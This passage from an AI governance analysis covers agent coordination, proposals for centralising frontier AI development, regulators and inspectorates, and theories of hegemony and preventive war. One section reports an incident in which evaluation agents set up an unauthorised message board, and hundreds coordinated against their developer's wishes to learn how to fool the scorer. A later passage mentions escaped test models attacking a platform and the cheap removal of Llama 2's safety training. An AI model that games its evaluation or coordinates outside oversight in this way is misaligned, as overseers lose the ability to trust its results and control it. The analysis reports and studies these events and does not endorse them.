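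Enforcement depends on what the agents have promised. Software can hold a payment until a delivery arrives, and a camera can show whether a truck stayed out of a street. It is much harder to confirm that an agent deleted a confidential file or stopped working on a forbidden project. A mediator like Ng and Shen's couldn't help with either of those promises, because nothing would go through it. *AI Mediators* (2026) proposes mediating earlier, when owners decide how to design their agents, so that the designs serve the group as well as each owner. This might prevent some disputes between agents, but an owner who benefits from a selfish agent would still have to agree.

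### Twelve hundred agents with no appointed leader

The largest known case of agents organising themselves was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined it for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, each meant to work alone. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and one of these agents started a message board without permission. About 1,200 agents used it, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

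One agent began handing out work and complained of "too many duplicate efforts", although OpenAI hadn't put any of the agents in charge. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, but this sometimes failed and conflicts broke out.

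This many agents could communicate because they shared one board, which needs no more links than a hub. Kim and colleagues hadn't tested shared boards, because older systems that used them relied on structured messages instead of ordinary language. Their results for small teams may therefore make large groups look harder to coordinate than they are. But nobody has compared the July agents with an orchestrated group doing the same work, and an orchestrated group might have needed far fewer than 70,000 messages.

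These agents also had unusually little to bargain over. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to a single internal model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents with impossible tasks all had the same goal, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Agents working for rival companies would have more reason to deceive each other.

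The incident is much better evidence that low coordination costs can be dangerous for outsiders, as Keohane said of alliances and cartels. OpenAI had authority over all of these agents, yet they worked together for days against its wishes. An orchestrator would not have prevented this unless it could also see messages that bypassed it. An owner could try to block all direct contact between agents, but would then lose whatever they gain from legitimate cooperation. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had already been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, before the July incident.

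The investigators had six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Some of the more detailed counts rely on messages they had to reconstruct.

They also found that the runs of the attack's main coordinators had ended by the morning of 12 July, and that activity then fell sharply. The group may therefore have come to depend on a few leaders, even though none had been appointed. But many other agents' runs had also ended by then, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer, so the remaining agents may have had less reason to continue.

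## How much to centralise: one project, one regulator or a shared inspectorate

All the agents that joined the July attack belonged to OpenAI, but the companies that build such agents have no common owner. People who want a common authority over these companies disagree about how much it should control. Some would merge the companies' most advanced work into one project. Others would keep the companies separate and make them apply for a licence before training a powerful model. An inspectorate could examine the companies without giving them orders, and national regulators could keep their own rules and recognise each other's.

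### Merging the Western projects

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). AGI means AI that matches the most capable people at most mental tasks.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a merger of this kind in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). By "Western" they mostly mean American. The government would either combine the existing projects or shut down all but the leading one, and would have to keep new ones from starting.

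Hadshar and Davidson think a single project might not reduce racing by much. It would have no Western competitor to beat, but teams inside it could still compete, and a regulator could slow down separate companies. Competition can also help safety, since companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible. They thought good regulation was fairly feasible, but two years later the White House accord still didn't limit anyone's pace, which makes the case for a merger somewhat stronger than they suggested.

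The effect of centralising on racing with China depends mainly on the size of America's lead. A country that is far ahead can stop for safety work without being overtaken, so speeding up now could reduce racing later. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the lead, but China could pool its own in response. The table shows some possibilities, using invented figures for how many months each country takes to build AGI.

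| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American companies | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Merger, and China doesn't react | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Merger, and China merges its projects too | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Merger, but bureaucracy slows the American project | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the third row, AGI arrives earlier in both countries and the United States has less time to spend on safety. Even a long lead might go unused, because a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that China would speed up and the race would intensify. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American project might start that race.

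The effect of a merger on security is harder to judge. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and better government protection, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. Hadshar and Davidson argue that the government could protect several companies instead. A reader of their analysis objected that with several projects, an attacker needs to breach only the least secure one.

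If five companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. A merged project would be safer unless the extra attention it attracted raised its chance from 5% to more than 23%. But this assumes a thief would accept any of the five models. A thief who wants only the best model has one target either way, so the extra attention would make the merged project less safe. That fits Hadshar and Davidson's view that a merger would do more to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the means and the motive to try harder.

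Another reader thought the most important effect was missing, because centralising would probably slow progress massively. The reader's example was fusion power. Researchers on many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, but supporters of one design, the tokamak, then won most of the government money for decades, and progress became very slow. Someone else replied that fusion may have centralised because it was hard, and that recent start-ups owe more to better magnets and electronics. The Manhattan Project is also inconclusive, because it did more to start a field than to merge existing projects.

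Hadshar and Davidson had treated bureaucracy only as a threat to the American lead. In their reply, they conceded that delay could also buy time for safety work, but they didn't welcome a slowdown from general incompetence, because an inefficient project would probably be inefficient at safety too. And if China kept its pace, a slow American project would lose the lead that was supposed to make a pause possible.

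Hadshar and Davidson guess that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. A third reader pointed out that concentration of power matters less if AI systems are likely to take control from everyone. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, whereas Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Barnett and Scher also oppose an American national project, rating its risks of loss of control, war and lasting bad government as high, and only its risk of misuse as low. These ratings are judgements, but both pairs reject the same plan despite disagreeing so much about the main danger.

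### Selling shares to the rest of the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies in which people and governments worldwide could buy shares. A company's host government could still ban a dangerous product, or halt development until the company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

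Shared ownership would mainly reduce security costs between countries. A government that owns shares in a rival's project gains if the project succeeds, so it has less reason to sabotage it. Politicians and wealthy investors would also have a personal reason to oppose the project's seizure. Bostrom likes that company law already exists, whereas an international organisation could take years to set up. He admits that China would probably keep its own project, because the United States might refuse to export its best AI. Dividends wouldn't make up for that if China felt militarily threatened.

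He also argues that his model is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

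But control of a company depends on votes, and some shares can carry more votes than others. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of a company's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. He says voting rights should ideally be spread widely too, but founders would have a strong incentive to keep the shares with the most votes.

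Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether there should be one company or several. If there are several, his model does little to stop them racing each other. If there is one, the government would have to refuse licences to the company's competitors or make them merge, which would require nearly the same powers as a national project. His proposal mostly concerns who owns the companies, and he leaves the safety rules to governments. He expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow if AI advances very quickly, and suggests placing officials inside the company in that case. Foreign investors might then doubt the government's promise not to take the company over.

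### A project owned by several governments

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, tentatively prefers a project that democratic governments own jointly. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he models his design on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. The AGI project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later.

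| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, whether or not they join | 10% |
| Countries and companies that buy in later | 23% |

Member countries would ban companies from training a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved. Non-member countries that respected the limit would receive some of the profits, restricted access to the models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut off AI-related trade with those that broke it. It would hire existing developers and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise carry out. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it would be worth it if the project gained a long enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous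 points.

Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have no votes. The United States, with 52%, could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together own 67%, so if unsold shares counted in the total, one dissenting founder could block a major decision until more countries bought in. If only the founders' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and would need only the agreement of five of the other eight founders.

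Half the data centres would be in the United States, which might be tempted to take them over once AGI existed. MacAskill would therefore give every founder's leadership access to switches that shut the data centres down, and split the encrypted weights among the founders. Such a switch could also let one government hold up the whole project. For his own model, Bostrom suggests that data centres keep running as long as enough participating countries send a signal, so that no single country can stop them.

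MacAskill expects an international project to involve less racing than regulated companies would, and probably better security, but also more bureaucracy, less innovation and more concentrated power. It would replace bargaining among companies with bargaining among governments. Bostrom is sceptical of international projects in general. They would need a great deal of public money, and secrets would be harder to keep with staff from many countries. Founding one also would not make other projects disappear. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building a rival network, Intersputnik.

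### What a regulator can do, and when

The European Union already has a regulator with substantial power over developers. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, gained the right to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three main powers:

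- It can demand documents about how a company trained and tested a model.
- It can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code.
- It can order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, that would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also make a company's offer to change its behaviour legally binding without imposing a fine, which a voluntary pact can't do.

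The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that more than thirty companies received requests. In October the Commission confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI were among them.

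Those two requests followed attacks by models that the companies were still testing, and lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the Commission wouldn't enforce the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened at Hugging Face.

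This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to control the pace of development. On this interpretation, the rules wouldn't apply to a company that spent months using an unreleased model to build a better one, as long as nothing escaped. A licensing regulator would have to approve a large training run before it began. MacAskill's limit would work this way for companies in member countries. Hadshar and Davidson also mention central approval of much more capable models as a way to govern several projects without merging them.

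Like any legal limit, a licensing requirement would bind holdouts and remove the antitrust risk. But the regulator would have to predict which training runs were dangerous before anyone had seen the models, and a cautious regulator would delay many harmless runs. Developers would lobby over every threshold. The regulator would also need to know where the advanced chips were to catch anyone who trained without a licence.

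The office would also need enough staff. Christoph says the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Split evenly among thirty companies, that would be about five people each, fewer than METR has at Anthropic alone. The office would presumably concentrate on the largest developers, but it would still have to rely heavily on what they told it.

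Europe's experience supports having one enforcer. Under its data protection law, 27 national authorities share the work, and Christoph says this has slowed enforcement. The Commission deals directly with developers of general-purpose AI models, but responsibility for AI as a whole remains divided. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and a separate body supervises those that EU institutions use, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes.

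### An inspectorate that can't give orders

The usual precedent for an international inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the UN Secretary-General and Sam Altman have called for a similar body for advanced AI. The agency's inspectors check what governments declare about their nuclear material and report what they find, but they can't close a reactor. When North Korea expelled them in December 2002, the agency could do little except report it publicly.

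A shared inspectorate may be enough when the hazard is in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep to a safe pace if they learn of cheating promptly. When the hazard is low, they would race regardless of what the inspectors reported.

A shared inspectorate would also avoid duplication. Five developers would need 20 inspections to check one another, while a common body would need only five. Each company would open its files to one outsider instead of four competitors. The inspectorate would need a legal right to enter, so that companies couldn't shut it out after a disagreement, and a right to publish its findings. It wouldn't need the power to fine companies or set limits, so it would have much less power to abuse. Its staff could still leak secrets or grow too friendly with the companies they inspect.

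Inspecting known laboratories wouldn't reveal a training run in an undeclared data centre. To find such a run, the inspectorate would have to track chips and perhaps electricity use. Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it if they decide to. An inspectorate could do the monitoring, but stopping development would require a body with the power to give orders. Barnett and Scher rate building an Off Switch, followed by an international halt, as low-risk except for a moderate risk of lasting bad government. They also call it difficult to implement, and a halt that failed would be much riskier than their ratings suggest.

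China may refuse even an inspectorate. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), says China can't accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes. It also says the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home. Inspectors who only counted chips and measured computing power would be less intrusive, but they could miss a developer that had found a way to train a dangerous model with far less computing power than the limit.

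### Whether several rulebooks cost more than one

Developers often complain about having to follow different rules in different places, but how much extra work this creates depends on what the rules require. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU expects companies to report incidents immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer covered by all three could write one report to meet the shortest deadline, then adapt it for the other authorities with little extra work.

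Separate testing requirements are more expensive than separate reporting formats. Suppose a full set of safety tests costs a developer 10 units, and formatting the results for one regulator costs 1.

| Arrangement | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Four regulators, each requiring its own tests | 44 |
| Four regulators that accept the same tests but use their own forms | 14 |
| One regulator | 11 |

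With these invented figures, accepting the same tests saves 30, and replacing the four regulators with one saves only 3 more, so most of the benefit of common rules is available without a single regulator. The exception is when rules contradict each other and one regulator has to give way, for example when one requires a company to publish something that another tells it to keep secret.

Putting real numbers in this table would require separating the work that companies do only because of regulators from the tests they would run anyway. For a rough sense of scale, Bostrom estimates that complying with stock market listing rules costs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars around $100 million a year. He considers this relatively insignificant for leading AI developers, but the same cost could ruin a small company, as critics of an AI cartel fear. AI safety rules may cost much more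 or much less.

Duplication can also make regulators more likely to catch a dangerous flaw, a benefit the table leaves out. If each regulator has a 60% chance of spotting the flaw and they test independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 84% with two regulators and 94% with three. If they all rely on the same tests, a mistake in those tests can mislead them all. Sharing tests makes sense for minor or familiar problems, but a second independent set may be worth the extra 10 for a flaw that could cause a catastrophe.

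### Agreement without a single authority

Kerry and colleagues think it is too early to consolidate international AI governance. They would rather expand the existing mixture of standards bodies, safety institutes and regional agreements, so that governments can try different approaches and a failure in one place doesn't stop work elsewhere. Their model is the internet, which runs on shared technical standards with no central governing body. They acknowledge that the internet also helped to spread harmful information and engineers had to add security later. Adding security later is a worrying precedent for AI, because an escaped model might do great damage before anyone could fix the problem.

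Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that governments don't need identical rules if different rules achieve the same result. He calls this functional equivalence. From 1,041 policy documents issued by international bodies, he concludes that very different organisations are arriving at similar priorities. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC stresses that human officials must authorise decisions, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov thinks both approaches make decisions open to challenge.

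That seems optimistic, because telling people about a decision isn't equivalent to having an official review it. Someone who learns that a program rejected their loan application may still have no way to appeal. Policy documents are also better evidence of what organisations hope for than of what companies do. But the general idea is useful. A regulator could check whether a foreign company's safety tests catch the same dangers as the regulator's own tests, even if the paperwork differs.

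Functional equivalence works much less well for limits on training. If one country allows runs of up to 10^26 operations and another allows ten times as many, a company that can move will train in the second, and the first will be no safer. Recognising each other's rules can work when each country's rules mainly protect people in its own territory. When the danger crosses borders, the country with the loosest rule largely determines how safe everyone is, and somebody has to persuade or compel it to tighten that rule.

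Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international coordination on frontier AI is close to impossible at present and may become feasible only after a crisis. Chernobyl led to nuclear agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. But they warn that rules written in a hurry can be bad. They advise drafting treaties in advance and giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, because crisis responses work best when they build on existing institutions.

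Even then, a crisis might not produce a central authority. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to warn others of accidents that could affect them, but it gave nobody the power to shut down another country's reactors. The attack on Hugging Face was a much smaller shock, and the response so far has been similar. The European Commission used investigative powers it already had, and American developers signed an accord that nobody can enforce. Waiting for a larger shock is also risky, because the disaster that persuades governments to act might be one they can't recover from.

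The table compares how the four forms of authority would change coordination costs. It leaves out losses from abuse, which would probably be greatest for the single project.

| Form | Costs that fall | Costs that rise | Power it must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single merged project | Bargaining and racing among the developers it absorbs | Running the project; probably guarding against countries outside it | To close or absorb developers and ban large training runs elsewhere |
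| Licensing regulator | Persuading holdouts; the legal risk of a common limit; racing at home | Staff; delays to harmless training; lobbying over thresholds | To refuse a training run before it starts and punish unlicensed ones |
| Inspectorate | Negotiating access; duplicate inspections; fear of secret advances | Inspectors; protecting the secrets they see | To enter laboratories, track chips and publish findings |
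| Regulators that recognise each other | Duplicate tests and paperwork | Checking that foreign rules are equivalent; dealing with developers that move to the loosest country | Ordinary legal powers at home, and none over each other |

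## Whether the order would last

A dominant power's rivals can stop guarding against each other only while it stays in control. If it falls after ten years, everyone has paid for the struggle that set it up and must then pay for the struggle to replace it. A dominant order is likely to last if four things are true:

- The leader is so far ahead that challenging it looks hopeless.
- Rivals gain more by staying inside the order than by leaving it.
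- The cost of enforcing the order doesn't outgrow the leader's income.
- Power passes to the next ruler without a fight.

### How far ahead is far enough

Many theorists expect states to combine against any state that becomes too strong. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that they stop trying once one state is far enough ahead. The United States then led in military, economic and technological power at once, which he thought no earlier leading state had done. A coalition against it would have had to overcome its members' distrust of each other. The likely challengers were also neighbours, so any that armed against the United States would have alarmed the others first.

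The larger a state's lead, the more rivals have to join together to outweigh it. If a leader has 30% of the world's power and five rivals have 14% each, any three of them can outweigh it. If the leader has 45% and the rivals have 11% each, all five have to join, and the leader can break up the coalition by buying off one member.

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in his textbook *World Politics* (1958), also holds that unequal power keeps the peace. It predicts that war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing rules becomes about as powerful as the leading state. A challenger that is content with the rules is much less dangerous, which may be why the United States could overtake Britain without a war.

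The evidence for this theory is narrow. Ma and Kang point out in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that nearly all the cases its supporters study are European and come from after 1820. Michael Beckley argues in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) that rising powers have often turned violent when they realised they wouldn't catch up, so a leader that pulls away isn't necessarily safe. A large lead also doesn't deter everyone. Nuno Monteiro calculated in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war, mostly against much weaker opponents.

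America's lead in AI probably doesn't meet Wohlforth's standard. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. China's belief matters more for deterrence than the true gap. China also has nuclear weapons and a huge manufacturing industry, so a lead in AI alone wouldn't be the all-round lead Wohlforth described, unless AI soon made the other kinds of power much less important.

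### Why a rival might fight while it still can

Even if a very wide lead would deter rivals, they can see it coming and may act before it arrives. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states that know war is costly don't make a deal instead. One reason is that a state that is getting stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it won't demand more later. The weakening state may then fight because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

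In a two-period example with invented numbers, two countries dispute something worth 1 in each period. The declining country would win a war now with probability 0.6, the war would reduce its payoff by 0.1, and the winner would take everything in both periods. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the declining country.

If the declining country waits, the rising country can now offer it at most the whole of the first period, worth 1. In the second period, the rising country will concede only as much as the declining country could get by fighting then.

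| Chance of winning after waiting | First period | Second period | Total from waiting | Total from fighting now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Fight |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Wait |

The declining country is indifferent between fighting now and waiting if waiting would cut its chance of winning to 0.2. This assumes that both countries know the odds, care only about the average result and value the two periods equally. It also assumes that the rising country makes the offers and that the loss from war would be the same in either period. If that loss were more than 0.2, the declining country would never fight in the first period, because it could get 1 by accepting the first offer.

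Even when the declining country fights, there is a deal that both countries would prefer. If the war also takes 0.1 from the rising country, that country gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from it. If they agreed instead to give the declining country the whole first period and 0.2 of the second, it would receive 1.2 and the rising country 0.8, so both would do better than in a war. But when the second period came, the rising country would have no reason to hand over the 0.2. An authority above both countries could force it to, but nobody could if the rising country were itself about to become the authority.

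Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army, and even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could have pushed much harder in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. No one could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself, and he cites Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own.

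A rising state can reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, partly for this reason. In the example, the rising country would have to leave its rival more than a 0.2 chance in the second period. An AI leader might do this by selling chips to its rival, or by letting it share control of the data centres, as MacAskill would let his project's founders do.

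Asking the weaker side to make the concession is harder. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A government that had to surrender its largest data centres to join a global AI authority could reasonably have the same worry.

### Growing faster than a coalition can form

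A preventive attack or a coalition needs time to organise. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an online essay from August 2026, builds its whole argument on this. The essay followed public debate between the investor Gavin Baker and two Anthropic representatives, including Dario Amodei, and tries to explain why some people at Anthropic find it plausible that a single company will end up dominant. It argues that an actor becomes a hegemon if its power becomes self-sustaining before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and respond. The essay calls this threshold escape velocity.

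How fast a leader grows affects whether its rivals have time to unite against it. If a leader has 10 units of power, its rivals together have 90, and only the leader is growing, it needs about 3.2 doublings to overtake them combined. That takes about 13 months if its power doubles every four months, but more than six years if it doubles every two years. Rivals that needed three years to form a coalition would be too late in the first case and have plenty of time in the second.

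The essay cites Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which all advanced quickly and then slowed, giving their enemies time to unite. Even the United States and the Soviet Union, which were ideological enemies, fought Germany together. The essay therefore predicts that a fast transition to superintelligence would produce an American hegemon, while one that took decades would give China and smaller powers time to unite.

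These examples are less encouraging about coalitions than they look. Several coalitions against France failed before one beat Napoleon. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and changed sides only when Germany invaded it in 1941. Threatened states may not unite until the leader attacks them, even when they have plenty of time, and an AI leader might not need to attack anyone.

The essay argues that companies are beginning to form a coalition against Anthropic, citing a price war that Meta started and large AI companies' joint support for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. But companies also cut prices and give products away when nobody is close to dominance. Fast-growing revenue also isn't the same as power over others, since a rich company still has to obey its government.

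A reader commenting on the essay adds that copies of one AI, or AIs from one company, could probably coordinate much better than AIs from different companies. If that removed the limit Coase saw on a firm's growth, a leader would gain more from each extra unit of computing power than a coalition of separate companies would. The July attack is some evidence for this, since most of its agents ran on one internal OpenAI model, but the experiments with orchestrators showed that extra agents often add little.

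### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival might not need a coalition if it could wreck the leader's project. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, and that the threat of sabotage already deters such bids. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

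A rival could begin by spying on a project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

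Deterrence of this kind depends on detecting a bid for dominance in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could miss a breakthrough or mistake ordinary progress for one. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better training method, so governments that watch only for large data centres may attack a harmless project and overlook a dangerous one.

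Analysts at the RAND Corporation have also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker, so neither side wants to strike first. Sabotage may delay a project by only a few months, and its owner can repair the damage and improve its defences. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would also mean attacking a nuclear power, so a threat to do it might not be believable.

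The two-period example suggests another weakness. If a rival expects to be able to sabotage the leader's project as easily next year as today, it can wait. If the leader starts moving its data centres underground, later sabotage becomes less likely to succeed, and the rival has a reason to strike before the work is finished. Better security could therefore provoke an attack. Merging all the American projects might do the same, because rivals would see one obvious target and a clear sign that America was trying to win.

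### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks can make some of these mistakes less likely. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. At a summit in Washington that week, they agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

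Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

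An incident channel could be useful if an AI agent escaped from one country and attacked a hospital or a power grid in the other, since the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Neither step requires a common authority. However, a government that was behind an attack could use the channel to lie.

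The talks do much less to ease the fear of being left behind. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump also said "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term, super intelligence. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes this remark, along with a Chinese trade scholar, Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead. If he is right, Washington is asking China to trust that America won't exploit its lead later, which is the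 kind of promise that Fearon's declining state can't rely on.

### What rivals gain by staying inside

China would have more reason to accept an American-led order if it got something valuable in return. Chips are the obvious candidate, but the two aims of American policy conflict here. Refusing to sell them may lengthen America's lead, but it also gives China a stronger reason to make its own, as Trump acknowledged at the same press conference. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent says China has ordered few because it is building its own supply. The more chips China makes, the less leverage America has from offering to sell them or threatening to withhold them.

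Open-weight models weaken the offer further. If a country values access to the best American model at 100 and can download a free model it values at 80, joining the American order is worth at most 20. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Countries that accept can use capable models without agreeing to American rules, although they may come to depend on Chinese developers instead.

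The value of joining therefore depends on how far open models trail the best ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in late 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. The estimate was based on benchmark scores, so the gap in practical work could have been wider, and it may have changed since. If an authority found a dangerous capability in a leading model, a three-month gap would give it about that long to prepare for anyone having the capability. If it made its members pause while open developers abroad continued, open models could catch up in roughly the same time, though they might take longer if they had been relying on the leaders' methods and outputs.

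### Whether enforcement becomes too expensive

Even a leader willing to pay for order may become unable to afford it. Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a dominant state expands until further expansion would cost more than it brings in. After that, the cost of defending its position tends to grow faster than its income. Its military and economic techniques spread to competitors, its allies let it pay for defence, and its citizens want to consume more and invest less. The state can raise taxes, give up some commitments, or attack the challenger while still ahead. The last option is the preventive war in Fearon's model.

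If the cost of enforcement keeps growing even slightly faster than the leader's income, it will eventually use up all of that income. For example, if enforcement costs 40 in the first year and grows by 4% a year, while income starts at 100 and grows by 2%, this happens after about 47 years. Well before then, the leader would have to underfund everything else it pays for.

The cost of enforcing a limit on AI training could rise much faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today (the limit in MacAskill's proposal) would take 10^26 in a little over two years and 10^25 in about four and a half. The authority would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting more data centres, or let more developers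 reach a level it once thought dangerous.

Inspecting training runs no longer helps with a model once its developer has published the weights. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one graphics processor and less than $200 per model. An authority could ban developers from publishing dangerous models, but if a single country refused to enforce the ban, a developer there could make one available to everyone.

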